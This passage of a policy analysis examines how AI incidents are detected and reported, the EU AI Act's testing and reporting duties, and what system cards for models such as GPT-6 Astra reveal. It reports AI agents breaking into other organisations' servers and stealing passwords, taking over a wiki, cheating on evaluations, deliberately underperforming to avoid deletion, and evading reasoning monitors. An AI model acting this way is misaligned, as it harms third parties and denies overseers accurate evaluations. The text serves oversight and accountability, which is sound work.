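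An incident of this kind becomes public only if the company publishes it or an outsider finds it. The earliest known activity dated from May until Transluce searched public records and found some from March, and possibly some from November 2025.

Even modest losses at each stage add up. Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year and monitors cover 20 of them. The monitors recognise 15, staff pass 10 on to senior managers, and the company publishes five. If the company then monitored everything and the later stages worked as before, it would publish 25. The public would see five times as many incidents with no change in how the models behaved. (These numbers are invented.)

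OpenAI is expanding its monitoring, aiming to cover all work in which a model is connected to tools. It should therefore find more incidents at first, even if its models improve. Searches like Transluce's could help show whether incidents are becoming more common or OpenAI is just detecting more of them, because better monitoring inside OpenAI wouldn't by itself change how many traces its agents leave on other people's websites.

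## The European Union's duty to test and report

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them and report what goes wrong. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later and does so through its AI Office. When the rules took effect, only the EU and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

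### Article 55 and Article 73

The strictest rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could do widespread harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

Article 55 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to evaluate such a model with standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art" (Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the text). The evaluation must include documented adversarial tests. The provider must also reduce systemic risks, protect the model from attackers and report serious incidents without undue delay.

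President Biden's 2023 order left companies free not to test, which is the weakness that Matthews and Postlewaite describe in their model. By contrast, a provider that skips its tests breaks EU law. But the provider still designs the tests, so it could run a weak one if it would rather not know about a danger.

Article 73 creates a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance in September 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Under the draft, providers must report harm even if their system caused it only indirectly. For example, the provider must file a report if a doctor harms a patient by relying on a system's misreading of a medical test, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk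 rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Article 73 should therefore produce few reports, if any, before then.

### How a provider tests a model under the Code

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, and a provider can show that it complies with the Act in some other way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes.

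A signatory starts by identifying risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. It adds any others it finds by looking at past incidents, similar models and information from the AI Office. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

The developer then evaluates the model. The results have to be accurate, reproducible and informative about how the model would behave outside the test. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody expected.

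The Code's rules on elicitation are unusually specific. Testers must use state-of-the-art techniques and guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They must draw out at least as much ability as the attackers in the scenario could, and give the model the tools it will have in real use. They also need enough time, with 20 business days given as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

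Next, the provider compares the results with risk tiers it set in advance, leaving a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. If a risk is unacceptable, it can't go ahead until it reduces the risk and reassesses the model.

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed, or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, the provider must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including its least restricted version. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

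By the time of release, the AI Office must receive a Model Report containing:

- the provider's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would fail
- all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, with an account of how testers ran and scored each test and elicited the model's abilities
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks
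- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had
- any reports by outside evaluators, or the reason there were none
- plans for developing the model over the next six months.

If the AI Office agrees, a provider can send a shorter interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days late. The provider must generally update the report on its most capable models every six months.

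### Deadlines for serious incidents

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

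The time limit runs from when the provider learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause and any patterns the provider has noticed, such as data on near misses.

The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents. They must check police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and tell users and other companies how to report problems. SB 53 does not require this.

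### Would a failed internal test count?

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that ..." one of four outcomes: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the Act alone, a cyberattack counts only if it leads to one of these outcomes, but the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list.

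Suppose a model escapes its test environment but only reads some public web pages. Nobody has been harmed, so this is at most a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The provider doesn't have to file an incident report, and would have to update its Model Report only if the escape seriously undermined its case that the model was acceptably safe.

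If the model then breaks into another company's servers and steals passwords, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, a signatory would probably have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the Act alone, the duty to report would depend on whether the theft violated data protection rights or seriously damaged property. In either case, the provider could have to report even if no one was injured and the damage was less than $1 billion.

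It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion matters for the Hugging Face attack because an unreleased prototype carried out most of it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the breach but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. Other lawyers dispute whether the Act applied to the summer's incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article.

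Internal use of a finished model is a clearer case. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says a provider can count as having placed a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system to use. Models used only for internal processes are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. The rule could cover agents doing a company's everyday work, but it applies less clearly to a prototype that has only run in tests.

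Signatories to the Code accept a wider duty to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also says that the Act covers a model's whole lifecycle (Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026)). But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so a company facing a fine over a prototype could still argue that the Act didn't apply.

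### Where an easier test could still pass

Providers choose how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. These choices affect how hard they have to test, because their elicitation only has to match the attackers in the scenarios. A company that imagines a lone amateur hacker can run a much weaker test than one that imagines a professional gang. The text requires "appropriate" scenarios, which leaves room for the easier choice. The AI Office could catch this by comparing providers and asking why one left out an attacker that its rivals considered. The Code could also set a minimum for how capable the attacker must be. For companies' own security, it already describes an attacker equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but it doesn't require providers to use that attacker in misuse scenarios.

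The provider chooses the risk tiers as well. Each must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached, but the Code sets no figures. Suppose a hypothetical model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks in a weak test and would complete 60% in a strong one. If the provider had set the dangerous tier at 50%, the weak test would fail to show that the model could reach it. If the provider had set the tier at 80%, the model would score below it on both tests. Providers must justify their tiers in a safety framework that the AI Office sees without redactions, and they must log later changes, so officials would notice if a company raised a tier just as its model approached it. They would find it harder to tell whether the original tier was too high, since companies use different tests.

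A weak test would violate the requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation, but officials would probably need a stronger test of the same model, either their own or an outside evaluator's, to prove it. The random samples in the Model Report help only a little. If a software fault cut short 5% of the runs, five samples would have about a 23% chance of including one of them. Officials would need about 60 samples for a 95% chance, so they have good reason to use their right to ask for more. Even then, they might not recognise a model that was underperforming on purpose.

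A provider of a "similarly safe or safer" model is exempt from using outside evaluators, giving independent researchers free access, providing six-monthly updates and publishing a summary. To qualify, the model must score at most slightly higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, and the provider must not foresee any materially different risk scenario. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think it unsafe.

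This exemption seems most useful for smaller versions of existing models, because a new flagship will usually score higher than its predecessor. But a provider could skew the comparison by eliciting less of the new model's capability than the old one's. Small increases could also add up, because the Code doesn't clearly stop a provider from using one exempt model as the reference for the next. If each of ten models scored 2% better than the last, the tenth would score 22% better than the original reference. The provider has to justify the exemption in its Model Report. The AI Office could check for both problems by running the same benchmarks on the new model and the original one.

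### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed, according to Arab 48. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reported.

Meta still has to comply with Article 55 for any model the Act covers. Because it hasn't signed the Code, it can dispute what counts as a good enough evaluation, and it hasn't accepted the five-day deadline for cyberattacks. This could matter, since Meta was one of the companies whose AI systems broke into other organisations in 2026.

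### The Commission's powers and first requests

Before August 2026, the Commission depended largely on developers' cooperation. OpenAI offered it access to a new model that spring, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said that once its powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed (IAPP).

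The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a provider to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict or recall a model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier warned in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

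The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

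Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. One, on safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, went to an undisclosed group that included some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. If Mondaq is right, the Commission may have asked far fewer than 30 companies about their safety tests, although early coverage gave the impression that it had questioned more than 30 about safety. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)).

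In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Euronews, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, the office sent them about the summer's incidents because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined any provider under Article 55, opened formal proceedings against one, or published figures on serious incidents.

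### What OpenAI reported and what it didn't

The public learns about incident reports mostly from officials' answers to journalists. At the end of July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their test incidents before telling the public (TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*). OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly the day after it understood what its models had done, so it must have told the Commission well within the five-day limit. Anthropic took about a week to publish, so it could have told the Commission first and still have missed the limit.

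OpenAI reported to the European Union a breach that California's emergency office considered below its threshold. This is only weak evidence that the European duty made OpenAI disclose the breach, since the company made it public a day later.

According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no report on RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents used in May, or on DseWiki, a German website that they took over. Independent researchers exposed the RubyGems case. On DseWiki, they counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July (ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026)). Asked about the wiki in September, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. He may have meant the report about Hugging Face, because Euractiv reported 11 days later that OpenAI had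 not reported the wiki case.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, but the law may allow that reading. OpenAI described its agents' tasks at RubyGems as harmless and said it couldn't confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The wiki takeover was clearly unauthorised, but it isn't obvious that it caused serious harm. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* had already noted that the Code left the criteria for reporting unclear, which gave providers some leeway.

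On 16 September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such behaviour faster. The announcement followed a Commission warning to take incident reports seriously, but also months of bad publicity and pressure from American officials, so it can't be attributed to the European duty alone.

### Objections from industry and civil society

Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act is right in at least one respect, since the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. The usual reply is that signing is voluntary. Latham & Watkins also warned that the Code's extensive obligations may conflict with companies' existing procedures. The Code reduces the burden somewhat by letting providers reuse earlier assessments that still apply and cover several related models in one report. Smaller companies can also give less detail.

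Detailed rules can also encourage companies to run the listed tests and look no further. To discourage this, the Code requires open-ended testing and state-of-the-art methods instead of a fixed list of benchmarks. This also makes it harder for a developer to train a model specifically to pass the tests. However, it leaves no precise way to tell when a provider has done enough.

Critics of corporate secrecy object that signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. Some confidentiality is justified, because a full report could help an attacker, and companies may be more candid with a regulator than with the public. Outside evaluators also keep control over publishing their own findings. But none of this explains why the AI Office couldn't publish a yearly count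 of incidents by type and the number of companies that reported any.

Civil-society groups have also criticised the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that a single system fails once, when the more serious risks may come from several systems interacting (Tech Policy Press). The Hugging Face attack, for example, involved about 700 agents. The Code lets providers cover similar incidents in one report, which saves paperwork but could hide how often they happened unless the report gives a count.

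The discretion left to providers worries critics most if officials lack the means to check their work. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) questions whether officials have those means. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe). The office has since been adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (Fortune (2026)) and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on the results providers report (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)).

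That may be enough to check the most important models. If three testers spent the Code's 20 business days on each of the four main risks, they would use 240 working days per model, or roughly one person's working year. The office could do that for a few flagship models, provided it can hire people with the right skills and pay for the computing. By early December, it had not announced results from any such evaluation.

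## What developers' evaluation reports show and omit

The EU's AI Office can read a developer's test results in a confidential Model Report. Everyone else depends mainly on the system card, which describes a model's evaluations and risks and can also serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires. A card may describe dozens of tests without making clear how hard the testers tried or whether another scoring rule would have changed the result.

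### The cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can either attack many well-protected systems through previously unknown flaws or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems.

The table lists most of the cyber tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The scores of 39.0% and 42.4% come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch. Irregular is the firm whose exercises Anthropic's models were attempting when they broke into real organisations.

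| Test | Who ran it | Task | Attempts and effort | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | Exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | Five attempts per flaw, with the results pooled | 100% |
| ExploitBench with recent flaws | OpenAI | The same, using flaws that became public in June to August 2026 | Not described | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | OpenAI | Turn 869 known flaws into working attacks | No time limit, but a cap on output | 42.4% |
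| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | Work out what 262 programs do without their source code | Four attempts each | 99.2% solved at least once |
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Break 22 targets resembling OpenAI's internal software | Not described | 10 of 22 |
| Expert-led tests | OpenAI | Find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system | Up to 64 helper agents and web access; 41 hours for the browser, 12 for the operating system | Succeeded on both |
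| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | No public internet access; attempts not described | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Carry out long attacks | More than one attempt each | 9 of 10 solved at least once |

OpenAI doesn't specify in the cyber section whether the model's safeguards were on during testing. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the widely available version refuses advanced cyber requests, so the safeguards were probably off or weakened. Readers shouldn't have to guess, because the same score means something quite different if ordinary users could get that performance from the model.

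Results also depend on how a report counts repeated attempts. On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved 90% of the challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, were 60% and 27%. Astra's score is therefore 1.5 times Sol's on the first measure and 2.2 times Sol's on the second.

The expert-led tests are the most direct evidence for the Critical rating, and also the hardest to check. OpenAI ran "several" and describes two successes, but doesn't say how many targets Astra failed to break. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two testers may have defined "hardened" differently, or Irregular may have given the model less time. Either way, a reader with only Irregular's results would have less reason to rate the model Critical.

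OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system, their configurations and how the attacks worked, because some users may not have installed fixes yet. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department, supports withholding such details but asks evaluators to describe how they built and checked a test. The browser test shows why that description matters. Astra broke in after 29 hours, but OpenAI's experts then realised that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, which Astra needed another 12 hours to break. Outsiders couldn't have found this mistake without the configuration, so they depended on OpenAI to find and admit it.

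ISED also recommends a confidence interval for almost every score. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets in Sandbox Bench, which gives a 95% interval of about 27% to 65%. Its score could easily be noticeably different on another 22 targets of the same kind.

OpenAI warns that the perfect ExploitBench score may be inflated because Astra could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. When OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws made public after the model's knowledge cutoff, Astra scored 39.0%. The new flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

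### Results with and without safeguards

Developers can test a model before they add safeguards, to measure what it is able to do, or afterward, to measure what it will agree to do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should report both. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still be dangerous if somebody stole it or found a way around the refusals. Weak safeguards may be harmless today in a model that knows too little to be dangerous, but the same safeguards would be a problem in a more capable successor.

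A review of what leading developers had published found that the companies rarely tested both versions, their methods weren't standardised, and their results were often too vague to guide policy.

OpenAI did best, reporting results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but didn't say how often it refused, and didn't report results with safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Meta wrote only that it had detected no "meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1 for people intending harm. In a separate set of cyber tests, Meta described models as having no guardrails although they still refused some requests. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for its V3 model.

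Bowen and colleagues compared four models to show why both kinds of result matter. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be relevant to weapons. The questions were mild enough that the models almost never refused, which made the scores a rough substitute for testing without safeguards. To test the safeguards, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests. A filter selected the 39 it classed as unsafe, and another program graded the models' answers.

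| Model | Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o refused far less often, a difference that knowledge scores alone would not have shown. The knowledge scores were still needed because refusal rates could not show that o1 had more dangerous knowledge than Claude or Gemini, so a failure of its safeguards could do more harm.

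*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the work, sets limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. GPT-4o failed both. The paper calls these limits arbitrary, and all four models would pass if the knowledge limit were 80%. With only 39 requests, the chance error is about eight percentage points for GPT-4o and five for the others, which is small enough to distinguish GPT-4o from the other three but too large to rank those three.

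Bowen and colleagues say that testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests helps the developer prepare for its next model, even if the current one can't do anything dangerous. This is their response to the objection that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. They also acknowledge that creating a version without safeguards creates a target for theft, although they think good security can manage this risk.

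By their standard, the Astra card is mixed. OpenAI used a version trained not to refuse for several biology tests. It also tested the main model against jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusals) without the extra filters that protect the public product, and explained this clearly. The cyber section, which supports the card's most serious rating, is less clear.

### How a scoring rule changes the result

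METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face breach, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often in this set-up than any public model METR had tested. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

METR (2026) calculated the time horizon under three rules. The middle column of the table illustrates them with an invented example in which a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three.

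| What testers do with cheating | Invented example | Sol's time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard those attempts | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. By that rule, Sol was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Counting cheating as success would make Sol's time horizon at least 24 times longer. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the resulting interval is so wide.

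METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models. A card that reported only one of the three figures could have been accurate and still very misleading.

OpenAI had a similar problem with refusals in its biology tests. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI treats 80% as the warning level. Astra scored 63.3%, or 90% if refusals and incomplete safe answers count as correct. Those percentages mean Astra answered 38 questions correctly, refused or only partly answered 16, and got six wrong.

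SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refusals when it calculates scores. Doing the same for OpenAI's test would give a score of 38 out of 44, or 86%. The model is below the warning level under one scoring rule and above it under the other two.

OpenAI published both of its figures and used the higher one, which is the cautious choice. But the higher figure is adjusted for refusals, so training a model to refuse more often raises it and lowers the plain score, even if the model knows as much as before. OpenAI says this explains most of the large jumps in some of Astra's results. Testing a version trained not to refuse would avoid the problem, as long as that training didn't also damage the model's abilities.

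### What a passed test leaves open

A model can score badly on a test of dangerous ability for reasons unrelated to that ability. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model sees five candidate proteins, one of which binds to a target. Astra scored 0%, as did a version trained not to refuse, while the older Sol scored 7.6%. Picking one protein at random should be right about 20% of the time, so the zero probably reflects how Astra approached the question or how OpenAI scored it more than what the model knows. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because some early versions of the model worked out from the name of a computer setting that only one answer was right.

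A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that if Astra secretly tried to underperform, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

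Astra did this because OpenAI asked it to, so the experiment doesn't show that it underperformed in the tests behind its safety ratings. But a model may sometimes underperform without being asked. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers but submitted answers that earned a failing score, although nobody had told it to protect itself.

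A model can behave differently in tests only if it recognises them. O'Brien cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, published in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned that it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who searched transcripts for such statements would therefore miss most cases in which the model recognised a test.

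Good behaviour can be ambiguous for the same reason. METR found it reassuring that Sol's cheating was obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. It warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. Astra raises this concern. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol, but in other tests it was better at evading monitors.

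OpenAI has some evidence against the worst interpretation. Most of the successful evasion happened when testers asked for it, and Astra couldn't hide reasoning that it needed for a complex task. However, in one experiment, testers told Astra to attack a decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote less, and the monitor missed some of the attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

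Even when a model behaves honestly and the tester is skilled, the model can pass an evaluation because the tests left out the dangerous case. For example, OpenAI's scenarios for a cyber catastrophe include the disruption of industrial control systems, but none of the benchmarks it ran itself focuses on those systems. Time can also limit testing. The UK institute reported that it had been unable to test how well monitors could follow Astra during long tasks with software tools.

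### Declaring the assumptions

A low score is evidence of safety only if certain assumptions hold. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed that regulators require developers to publish and defend those assumptions, and that outside experts review the defence. Three of the assumptions concern existing models, and the Astra card has information relevant to each.

| Assumption | How it could be wrong | What OpenAI disclosed about Astra |
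|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered every serious threat | The model or an attacker finds a route that nobody thought of | Three kinds of cyber catastrophe; it shared its detailed biology scenarios only with selected outsiders |
| A model that fails the test would also fail at the real task | There is another way to do the real task | Reasons for choosing some biology tests, and doubts about where to set the limits |
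| Testers brought out the model's full ability | They used weak methods, or the model underperformed on purpose | A warning that the scores are lower bounds, and that it might not detect deliberate underperformance |

The second assumption is the easiest to see in practice. One test asks the model to predict how small changes affect a well-studied human protein. OpenAI argues that this task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly at it probably can't do the harder job. Astra scored 0.40, below the limit of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. An outside biologist could challenge the argument by finding a route to a dangerous design that doesn't need this skill. They could also challenge the limit, which OpenAI set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts and admits was difficult to choose.

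Barnett and Thiergart want to go much further than disclosure and let regulators stop development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. They also think nobody can currently show that testers have revealed everything a model could do when acting by itself. Taken literally, their rule could halt work on the most advanced models until someone can show this.

The disclosure requirement could be useful without the power to halt development, but it might also produce boilerplate. Developers can easily add a sentence to every card stating that scores are lower bounds. To be useful, that sentence would need to include an estimate of how much higher the true figure might be, such as how much scores rise when testers have twice as much time.

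### The appeal of dramatic results

Most of the incentives discussed so far push developers to find less, but Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* describes one that favors alarming findings about what a model can do. These findings attract journalists, and they also help the developer by making its model sound powerful. He argues that a headline is almost as good if the model does something dangerous in 1% of tests as in 50%, so developers have little reason to measure carefully. They can exploit this by choosing which results to feature and which testers get access.

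OpenAI's publicity for Astra partly supports him. On 7 August, nearly four weeks before the release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out a Critical rating. At launch, OpenAI advertised the 100% score on ExploitBench, though its own card says that score may be inflated.

But the impressive rating also brought burdens. OpenAI began using software tools to monitor all public use of Astra, which it says takes significant computing power, and at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A company that wanted only attention could have advertised the benchmark score and settled for a lower rating. OpenAI said it made the August announcement for the sake of transparency, but it might not have been able to stay quiet for long anyway, because rival labs and government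 testers were likely to discover the same abilities.

Dramatic results also seem to appeal less to developers when they show a model misbehaving. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's announcement compared two models on one test, in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target and Sol did so 48% of the time. The announcement left out outside testers' findings that Astra had invented identities and attempted simulated attacks on software maintainers, though the card included them. Socket has a reason to emphasise these findings because it sells protection against this kind of attack, but the difference between the announcement and the card fits a commercial motive, since customers want a capable model that behaves well.

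Leicht's incentive is most likely to encourage thorough tests of abilities that customers will pay for, such as finding software flaws. It gives developers less reason to look for bad behaviour or for skills with few legitimate buyers.

He also worries that people will stop paying attention if alarming results keep appearing and companies release the models anyway. Astra could add to this, since OpenAI gave it the highest cyber rating and still planned to offer it to ChatGPT subscribers within days of the launch. Whether this was reasonable depends on the safeguards, but OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on them.

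### Did the 2026 duties change the cards?

OpenAI reported o1's results with and without safeguards in 2024, before SB 53 or the EU's rules applied, so similar reporting in 2026 isn't by itself evidence that the laws worked. Much of the Astra card also covers subjects outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, such as the safety of teenage users, so OpenAI evidently has other reasons to publish.

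Comparing scores across cards is difficult too. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the Astra card only two months apart. In the later card, it dropped several older cyber tests, changed the ExploitBench scoring, which slightly raised results, and replaced the grading method for another benchmark. It had sensible reasons, including that models had nearly reached the maximum score on some old tests. OpenAI also warns readers not to compare most scores directly with those in earlier cards.

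Even a single card can change after release. OpenAI revised Astra's on three dates in September 2026, correcting health scores affected by a configuration error and removing a chart that might have confused readers. It listed these changes in a dated log. Without the log, a researcher who downloaded the card in October might not know that it differed from the launch version.

Google and Anthropic might offer a better test of the laws, because Bowen and colleagues found that each had reported only one side of the comparison. A researcher could repeat their review with cards from 2026. If both companies reported both sides, and developers not covered by the new duties had not made the same change, the laws would be a plausible cause.

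Regulators could make such comparisons easier by asking developers to run an old test alongside its replacement for at least one release. OpenAI did this for two of the biology tests it was retiring, so readers know that Astra scored zero on one of them.

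## Outside auditors and protected reporting

A developer that finds a fault in its own model may have to delay a release, pay a fine or answer awkward questions, so the company that tests most thoroughly can also face the worst consequences. Lawmakers in three states have considered reducing this disincentive by having outsiders examine the developer. Aviation officials took a different approach in the 1970s, when they began to protect people who report their own mistakes.

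### Illinois: an audit of the developer's own plan

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The act copies most of its definitions and duties from California's SB 53, including the computing and revenue thresholds. It adds a yearly outside audit, which has no counterpart in California or New York law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

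The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the part of the Act that covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk. Since that part requires the developer to follow its own framework, much of the audit consists of comparing what the developer promised with what it did. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to make 1,000 attempts at each hacking task before release, and the auditor finds only 200 in the logs. The auditor would report this as a deviation. If the developer had promised only "appropriate testing", 200 attempts may well comply, and even 20 may be enough.

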